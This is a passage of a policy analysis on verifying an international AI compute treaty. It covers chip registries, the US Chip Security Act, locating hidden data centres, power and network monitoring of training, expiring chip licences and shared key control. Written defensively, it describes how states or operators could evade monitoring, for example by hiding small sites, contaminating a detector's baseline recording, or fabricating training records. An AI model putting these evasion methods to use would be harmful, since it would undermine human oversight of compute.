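The best public count comes from Epoch AI's data, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known corporate owner. They call the units chips, but these are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because the total matches Epoch AI's own figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI bases the conversion on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas a registry would list physical chips.

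The registry would also need to record each chip's model, because no single conversion to a common unit suits every purpose. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. These growth rates mean that the total is now well above 20 million H100-equivalents.

Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group. The rest belongs to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of this, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Their figure is a guess, but a million H100s in one place could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

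It is much easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. Epoch AI has identified the facilities housing only about 15% of total AI computing power, or some 3 million H100-equivalents. It looked for large sites and relied on public evidence such as permits, company documents and satellite images. A registry with the legal power to demand addresses should locate far more chips, at least those whose owners want to obey the law.

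Smuggled chips distort even the ownership figures. Epoch AI works mainly from chipmakers' revenue and leaves smuggling out of its estimate for China, so a smuggled Nvidia chip is counted in the world total, but under the wrong owner. The clearest public evidence of the scale of smuggling is a 2025 *Financial Times* investigation, cited by Transformer, which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China covertly in three months. At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, this would be about 32,000 H100s, or fewer if smugglers charged more. Grunewald says single shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

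A registry that accounted for 99.8% of the world's AI chips could still miss a frontier project. The 32,000 H100s known to have been diverted in three months are less than 0.2% of the world total, and Nvidia calls them insignificant beside the capacity China already has, according to Infobae. But in a single cluster, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 90 days. A year of smuggling at the same rate would bring in about 130,000 H100s, more than a tenth of what Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners.

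### The Chip Security Act

The nearest precedent for a registry is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop exported chips from reaching China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

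Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism could be a periodic on-site audit, a declaration by a trusted company that it still has all its chips, a timed signal, or another method that the department found convincing. The department could also record each chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips. This record would amount to a registry of exported chips, but the text does not require the department to keep one.

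The text does not direct the department to require kill switches, hardware changes, or any mechanism at all for chips inside the United States. Companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, would not have to provide the mechanisms, but the department could still ask them for information, which might let it compare exports with factory output.

Industry groups have opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others called its tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a feasibility study first. The association wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible, according to Infobae. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

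A better objection is that foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports to the US government and buy from Huawei instead, once Huawei's chips are good enough. This is a serious problem for a purely American rule, but an international registry that covered every manufacturer would largely remove it.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that it provides for periodic rather than random audits, which would give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and Huizenga's text has the same wording. The department could also choose audits or declarations and never use timed signals, although Infobae reports that CSET found signals the cheapest option.

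The bill is close to becoming law. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to put it in the final defence package with minimal changes, and that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December 2026. Congress had not passed the package by 5 December, when lawmakers were arguing over unrelated parts of it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The leaders had not released the final text when Eastland wrote, so it may differ from Huizenga's version on points that matter here.

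Before Congress acted, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

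TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no timetable, and that Fleet Intelligence cryptographically confirms a chip's identity only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The tool covers a little over 100,000 chips. Even if all were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, they would make up roughly 1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025.

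### From a national system to an international one

The Chip Security Act would leave out most of the world's AI compute, because Epoch AI estimates that more than 70% of it is in the United States, as reported in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). An international registry would need the United States to report on its own chips as well as other countries'. This would be simple to organise for new chips, because two American companies could file most of the records. Nvidia and Google supplied about 88% of the computing power that major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*.

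Owners would have to declare chips already in use separately, and officials could compare those declarations with old sales records. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so their declarations would cover most of the stock. Older chips would also soon make up a smaller share. If total compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before the registry opened would account for 38% of total compute after one year and 15% after two. But a project that needed only 100,000 chips could still use old, undeclared ones, which inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to find.

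Chips made in China would be harder to track. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and June 2026, but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill. The registry could use Nvidia's records for some of these chips, but it would depend on reports from Chinese factories for Huawei's. The memory check would also be much less useful if the memory came from a Chinese supplier such as CXMT, because one government would then have authority over every company filing the figures.

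Koopmanschap and Barten suggest halting production at any factory that officials cannot track. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Without such checks, neither country could rely on the other's entries in the registry. The checks would probably require at least resident inspectors at packaging plants, in Taiwan and the United States as well as China.

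Companies would object to revealing how much compute they own and where it is, since competitors could work out their plans. Cryptography could partly solve this by letting each owner keep its detailed list and give the registry only a total and a short code computed from the list. If the owner later changed an entry, the list would no longer match the code. Inspectors could ask to see a random sample of entries and visit those chips. Rivals would learn little, but inspectors would still need access to the buildings.

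Governments will be even less willing to disclose military chips. A treaty could exempt them, but then a state could call any data centre military. A better compromise might be for each state to report how many chips its armed forces have, but not where they are. Officials could then check whether the military total and the civilian entries add up to the number of chips in factory and import records. A state could still use the exempt chips to train a forbidden model. An exemption for 5% of the 2025 stock would cover a million H100-equivalents, so the treaty would have to set a much lower cap.

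States would also have to agree on who may read the data. Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to a service that Nvidia runs, and customers can use them to satisfy American auditors. That arrangement suits export controls, but China, which questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips in 2025, is unlikely to accept it. An international body would need its own database and landmark servers, with software that both sides could examine. It would also have to restrict access to exact addresses, especially under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would let members bomb data centres. The registry could publish national totals and show each country's site records only to the inspectors assigned to it, but a state that feared an attack might still leave its most important site off the list.

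## Could inspectors find hidden data centres and check declared ones?

If a state leaves a data centre off the registry, officials have to find it by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute treaty into three tasks: finding hidden sites, bringing every new chip under monitoring as it leaves the factory, and making sure that nobody uses the monitored chips to break the rules.

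Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models come to need less compute, the first task to fail will be the search for hidden sites. Officials can track new chips at any compute threshold because so few factories make them, and could halt production as a last resort. They could also cut the power at a monitored site, but they have no such fallback for a site that nobody has found. Halting production and cutting power both assume a government that lets officials do so, a political question that Koopmanschap and Barten set aside.

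If every new chip goes straight into a monitored building, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before the treaty took effect. The number of hidden chips could not grow, though better algorithms would make them more useful each year.

### How small a site can satellites reveal?

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents turns nearly all of its 10 megawatts into heat. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside it, which is unusual for a building that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US figures showing that 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

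A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and has no outward sign of what is inside.

The evidence from actual images comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that judges whether a satellite picture shows a data centre. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the detection limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to see more than open researchers can.

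Searching a country for a data centre is harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that its searches of public sources can miss sites below 100 megawatts, because no news story or database mentions them. An automated search of satellite images could cover a larger area, but it would need a very low error rate. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

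Electricity records could shorten the list of sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and many cold stores and telephone exchanges also draw that much power steadily. Inspectors would need the state's cooperation to see the records, as they would to photograph sites from aircraft.

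All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, but a government that wants to hide one can weaken most of the outward signs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They describe this conclusion as very uncertain, and no public experiment has tested it.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's threshold for training compute. A site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about a month to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high threshold than a low one. Enforcing the low cap would depend on tracking chips and on people reporting violations.

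### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three use technology at the data centre: security features built into the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Only these three can help much when a site's location is unknown.

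Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and states could start them almost at once. Their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A project with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, engineers and researchers, any of whom might talk. A small site needs far fewer people, so human sources are less reliable there, and so are satellites. Baker and colleagues also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, which would be essential if the state was breaking the treaty.

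Interviews with researchers might expose inconsistent stories if the inspected state let them speak freely. Intelligence agencies can work without that state's consent, but other treaty members may be unable to check their reports. If an accusation rested on a secret source, the treaty body might have no evidence it could show the accused state.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected, so good monitoring of declared sites cannot make up for a poor search for hidden ones. A state could also combine a small hidden site with some unexplained work at a declared one, keeping each too small for inspectors to notice.

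### How quickly would hidden sites become sufficient?

Suppose a task needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and better algorithms and data cut the requirement by the same factor each year. The time until a smaller site is enough is

years = log(chips needed now ÷ chips at the smaller site) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If the computing power needed for a task falls to a third of its level each year, a task that initially needs 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 10,000 after about 2.1 years and 1,000 after about 4.2 years. It could then be done in a data centre that looks like a supermarket from above, instead of one that is hard to hide.

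The real rate is probably higher, though nobody knows it well. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Earlier estimates ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The rate is hard to measure because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend.

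| Yearly fall in required compute | Until 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough | Until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of Ho's range) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold (worked example) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years |
| Fiftyfold (high end of Ho's range) | 7 months | 14 months |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate slightly above the top of this range. It tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of a composite test score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a threefold yearly improvement in the efficiency of running models, rather than training them.

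These rates may not apply fully to a small secret project. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, some of it generated by larger models, and a secret project could probably copy that. But some improvements work best at large scale. In one experiment Ho cites, replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern holds for larger runs, a project with 1,000 chips would gain less than the frontier figures suggest.

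Chips are also improving. Satellites and power meters detect heat and electricity, so their detection limit is 10 megawatts rather than a fixed number of chips, and each new generation of chips will provide more H100-equivalents for the same power.

By Ho's best guess, if a treaty took two years to negotiate, the work it was meant to prevent could by then be possible at sites that satellites cannot distinguish. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) across continents over ordinary internet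 connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier models, but if it can, a state would not need one large hidden building.

### Accounting for the work at a declared site

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator records the work each chip has done and inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can. The inspectors then work out whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

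A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95% of them, 360,000 remain unconfirmed. At the same 40% utilisation as before, those would provide about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that monthly rate, the operator would need 16 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only two months to reach 10^24. A low cap therefore requires far more exact accounting, as well as a better search for hidden sites.

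The simplest way to start is to send inspectors, who can count the chips, compare them with the registry, and install cameras to show whether anyone removes them. Scher and Thiergart say states could do this immediately if they allowed access, and Ansari also rates inspection as ready to use. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at a rack whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

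#### Measuring power

A power meter for the whole building shows roughly how hard the chips are working, but it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A sensor on each chip's power supply reveals more, because training repeats a cycle of calculation and weight updates that leaves a pattern in the current.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a chip's electrical current can reveal prohibited training by clamping a sensor to the power line of one Nvidia H200 and recording for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained the detector only on permitted work (inference and idling), and it flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9% of five-second periods of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference,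 usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That is impressive for a method developed without examples of cheating, but it is far from a working system. The model had only 168 million parameters, and the simulated operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. False alarms would also be a serious problem at scale. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day.

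The detector also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator mixes training into that recording, the detector can miss training later. In one of Kimpson's tests, detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero when training made up about 5% of the sample used to set the alarm level. The detector still recognised undisguised training, so a simple check with a known training run would not have revealed the fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely, and perhaps run the permitted work themselves.

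Kimpson also summarises two 2026 studies that used labelled examples to build classifiers that recognise training. The classifiers reached 97% and 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions. Against the hardest disguises, detection fell to 43% in one study and as low as 48% in the other. An additional test in the second study brought detection back to at least 98%.

#### Limiting and recording network traffic

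Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a finished model for users mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent large training runs. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger run. This would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. But training methods are coming to need less communication, so a limit that works now may not work in a few years.

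Network devices could also record traffic for later checks. Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes devices called taps that copy the data passing between the operator's servers and turn it into hashes, the kind of short code a registry could use to detect altered lists. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but could later require the operator to produce a few of the original records, chosen at random.

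The design would fit existing chips, and most of its parts can be bought today. Cankaya thinks it must cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be acceptable.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a related device for the data centre's connections to the outside world. The device would make it hard for an operator to get the results of undeclared work out of the building unnoticed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

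#### Re-running samples of training

Hashes prove that a record has not changed, but the record might have been false from the start. Inspectors can test the record by repeating part of the work it describes. Developers already save a model's weights at intervals during training. Ansari describes a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, in which chips would also record a hash of the weights at each interval. Inspectors would rerun the training between two saved points of their choice, using the declared code and data, and check whether they got the same weights.

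Inspectors could check a training run by repeating a random sample of it rather than the whole run. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 stretches and fabricates 1% of them to hide other work. If inspectors re-run 300 at random, and each re-run reliably exposes a false stretch, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Re-running 300 stretches takes 3% of the original compute, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This would take 1,000 H100s nearly three months, so inspectors would need a substantial data centre of their own.

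Re-runs are less reliable in practice. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to accept small discrepancies, and a cheater may be able to hide something within them. An operator might also design code or data to pass the test while concealing the work's real purpose. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved research problem. They think the method could extend from training to inference.

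### Which methods are ready?

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research and development before anyone can use them. Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms and finds that those most useful for a treaty are generally the least mature, with inspection the main exception.

| Method | Readiness | Expected development time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Ready, if the state allows access | None |
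| Power meters for a whole site | Ready for rough estimates | None |
| Power sensors on individual chips | Kimpson tested a prototype on one chip | No estimate |
| Network taps and hashed records | Designs from existing technology | A few months for the demonstration device of Cankaya and colleagues |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Needs research and a trusted data centre | Years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
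| Counters built securely into chips | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread, in an estimate Ansari cites |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) give the most complete overall timetable, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could within five years of governments committing to a serious effort. Devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work, although the cost and difficulty of installing them everywhere are unknown. Over five years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 100,000-fold at Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, and about 240-fold even at threefold a year.

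The UN Scientific Advisory Board was more guarded in its 2025 brief on verification. The board considers it possible, now or soon, to verify how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is and how the developer divides it between training and inference. Nobody can yet reliably verify what is happening inside a model. The board found no consensus among experts on hardware that rival states could use to check each other. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

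The board suggests starting with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies would confirm the notice before providing the chips. The board calls this technically feasible. It would produce useful information about cooperative companies, but it would not reveal a government's hidden project, because the government could also control the cloud company.

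Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for unfinished verification technology, so states could verify many agreements soon with enough political will. This seems right for counting chips and confirming that machines are switched off. The argument is less convincing for monitoring a data centre that stays in use, because inspectors would need to see the code and data that the operator most wants to protect.

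### Protecting model weights, trade secrets and military work

An inspector who could examine everything in a data centre could also steal the weights of a frontier model, which may have cost billions of dollars to produce. Training code would reveal a company's methods, and customers' questions can contain medical, commercial or government secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even a site's location or capacity may reveal strategically sensitive information. Each government would have to assume that some inspectors worked for a rival's intelligence service.

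Most technical proposals try to let inspectors learn only whether a rule has been broken. Hashes partly achieve this, but inspectors will sometimes need to examine the data behind a hash. Harack and colleagues propose sending that data to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. An agreed program would check the data there and report only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below the threshold. The parties would have to agree on the centre's location, and it would be a major target for spies because it would handle both sides' most valuable models.

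Cankaya would keep confidential data on the operator's premises. Inspectors would send their requests to a sealed evaluation room at the site, whose only outside connection would be a narrow channel for the agreed answer. Companies should find this easier to accept than sending their weights abroad, even encrypted. It would also require building and guarding such a room at every monitored data centre.

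Another option is confidential computing, a security feature in some recent AI chips that runs approved code on private data and reveals only the output. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount. Ansari explains that manufacturers designed the current version to protect customers who share a cloud server, and that it does not protect the chip from physical attack. This is a weakness under a treaty, because the chip's owner may be the attacker.

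Both sides also have to trust the equipment that does the checking. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither the United States nor China could be sure that the other's chips had no hidden functions. Cankaya proposes avoiding any chip that both sides must trust. Each side would compute the hashes on its own simple processors and compare results. If someone had tampered with one side's device, the hashes would not match. Attackers could still practise in secret on copies of the equipment, but they would then have to defeat every layer of the real system at once without being noticed.

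Protecting the weights may not require perfect secrecy. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a spy who could leak 5,000 bits a second would need more than three years to copy a model with 70 billion parameters. Engineers could therefore accept very slow leaks and concentrate on stopping fast ones, which is much cheaper than stopping every leak. But a slow leak could still carry a password, a short piece of code or a description of a new training method.

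Cankaya notes that a mismatch between two hashes might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory, and the mismatch alone would not show which. If members treated every fault as a violation, the treaty would soon collapse, but if they accepted every excuse, a cheater could pass off violations as faults. Cankaya proposes that the two sides first test the system together to learn what ordinary errors look like, and agree in advance on how much more the operator must reveal at each stage of an investigation. That procedure will matter as much as the hardware, but Cankaya leaves its details open.

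Military sites are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues advise governments to start keeping AI data centres away from advanced weapons and other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors could later visit the data centres without seeing that equipment. They also suggest research into data centres built in containers, for armed forces that will not disclose where their computers are. Inspectors would check a container and fit it with monitors before the military moved it to a secret location. The monitors would have to report on the computing without revealing the container's location, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

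None of this would cover AI that runs inside drones, missiles or vehicles. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

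## Could chips be switched off remotely, and who would hold the switch?

Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run still need a way to stop it. If the state kept them out of the building, other treaty members might want to halt the chips remotely. People use the term "kill switch" for several quite different ways of doing this.

A command that disables a chip remotely, which is how people usually picture an off switch, is the weakest option against a determined cheat, because the owner can block the command from reaching the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off switch is a licence that expires. The chip then needs a fresh message to keep working, so it shuts down if the owner blocks messages.

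A milder measure is to limit a chip's speed or its links to other chips. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. But 100,000 H100s at 1% still have the computing power of 1,000 at full speed, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Manufacturers could also build in the limit on outside connections that Scher and Thiergart suggest, though Ansari rates this as speculative. Even so, Al Ramiah and colleagues note that developers can already spread training across sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

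Cutting power to a data centre works on any chip and takes effect at once, if someone also stops the backup generators. It requires people on site or a cooperative government. Without either, the only way to do it is sabotage or an attack.

### How offline licensing works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for expiring licences. The regulator signs licences with a private cryptographic key, and chips check them with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures.

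1. The manufacturer puts the regulator's public key in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it.
2. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing that identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
4. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature, the identity number, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
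5. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The owner can request a licence by email, so the chip itself never has to be online. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little over six days at 1.8 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100.

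The permanent record is the hardest part to add to existing chips, because an owner can rewrite ordinary memory and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests recording licences in tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last just over three months with daily licences or just over eight years with monthly ones. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number whenever it needed permission and accept only a licence made for that number.

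An owner planning to break the treaty might also save up licences. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue a chip more licences only after the chip provides signed proof that it has used its earlier ones.

Public documents suggest that the H100 already has the security features this design needs, including checking that its firmware comes from Nvidia and preventing a return to older versions. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months. Owners of existing chips would still have to install the update, and nobody with smuggled chips would do so. Petrie would make the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, but that would give owners who need neither no reason to install it.

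### What new chips could add

A state that owns the chips can attack them physically, and firmware gives little protection against that. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block would control an essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and would stop it unless the chip had a current licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is barely enough once designers add protection against physical attacks, but even several times as many would take up only a small share of the chip.

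To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. A state laboratory might manage this on one chip. If each chip took a laboratory a day, ten laboratories would need almost three years to unlock 10,000. Ansari considers it more serious if someone secretly inserts a flaw during design or manufacturing, since that could affect a whole production run.

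Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would do more than turn a chip on and off. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything that enters or leaves the chip. If someone broke in, the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could blow fuses that ruin the AI chip.

To enforce a compute threshold, each guarantee processor would count the operations behind every intermediate result and attach a signed receipt before passing the result to another chip. The processors would add up the receipts and block any step that would take the training run over the threshold. The regulator would learn that the run had stayed below the threshold, but not how the developer had designed the model.

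The same hardware could report violations without blocking anything, or require a licence only for large training runs. It could also permit some basic uses after a licence expired, such as work on small clusters or with approved models. A hospital could then keep running an approved diagnostic model during a diplomatic dispute. Petrie and colleagues compare this guarantee to a bill of rights. But it is only worth something if regulators cannot easily withdraw it, so they would also find it hard to correct a mistake in the basic rules.

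A FlexHEG's guarantee processor also cannot detect whether a user looking for flaws in software wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer could get around the threshold by training several smaller networks, each below it, and then combining them into one larger system.

No current AI chip has flexHEGs or security blocks. According to Ansari's April 2026 review, existing chips can verify their firmware and prove their identity, and a few years of engineering could add basic licensing. Locks that would withstand a state's efforts to break them still need research and new hardware. Nobody has yet published how much a guarantee processor would slow down the AI chip behind it. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

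### How long should a licence last?

A refusal to renew a licence takes effect only when the current one runs out. If a regulator discovered a dangerous project just after issuing 30-day licences, a developer with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 29 days, before they expired. With a week left, the developer could still perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. One day would allow 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty.

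Very short licences create a different danger. If a software fault or cyberattack shut down the issuer of one-day licences for a day, every chip that depended on it would stop. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that uses its processors. A treaty on data-centre chips would exempt most of that equipment, but hospitals and banks also rent cloud services that run on AI chips.

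The trade-off remains even if owners renew early. Owners who renewed a seven-day licence every day would always have at least six days left if the issuer failed, but a developer whose renewal the regulator refused would also have at least six days to continue a forbidden run.

Petrie recommends licences lasting several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Varying the length with the size of the cluster would probably be better. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a hospital with a cluster of that size could safely have a one-year licence, while a large training centre might get one day. Inspectors would have to check that nobody was connecting small clusters to form a larger one.

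Licences as long as a month are good enough against smuggling, because a chip that stops working after a month is worth little on the black market. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, predicts that such locks would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not replace export controls. Short licences matter most for large clusters that officials cannot enter to cut the power.

### Who would hold the keys?

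Under a licensing system, anyone whose signature is required can stop the chips by not signing. The simplest arrangement gives the private key to the manufacturer's government, which for most AI chips is the United States. The US could act quickly, and no other government could block it. But it could also threaten to shut down another country's AI industry during a trade dispute while continuing to license forbidden projects at home.

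An international agency would be less partisan, but its power would depend on what happens when its members disagree. If members had to approve every renewal, a state with a veto could shut down everyone's chips. If renewal were automatic unless members voted to refuse it, that state could use its veto to protect a state that broke the rules, including itself, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can. A single key held by the agency would also be an obvious target for thieves, and the country where it was kept could put pressure on the agency.

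Several states could instead control the key together. Cryptographers can divide a private key so that, for example, any five of seven holders can sign a licence but four cannot. If renewal needs k signatures out of n, then n − k + 1 holders can stop the chips by refusing to sign. A "five of seven" rule could therefore mean that five holders must agree to keep the chips running, which lets any three stop them, or that five are needed to stop the chips, which lets any three keep them running.

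| Who must sign a renewal | Who can stop the chips | Who can let a forbidden project continue |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's government | That government | That government |
| An international agency | Whoever can block a renewal | Whoever can secure a renewal |
| Any five of seven states | Any three | Any five |
| Any three of seven states | Any five | Any three |
| All seven states | Any one | Only all seven together |

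If chips needed five signatures to keep running, three hostile states could shut down a rival that had broken no rule by refusing to sign. If only three signatures were needed, a state that broke the rules and held a key could keep its chips running with the help of two other key holders.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a majority could also write rules to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country. They expect major powers to insist on a veto for that reason. They suggest that flexHEG rules expire after, say, three months. All the major powers would have to approve a new rule, but a majority could extend the existing ones. A single major power could then block a change without shutting down everyone else's chips.

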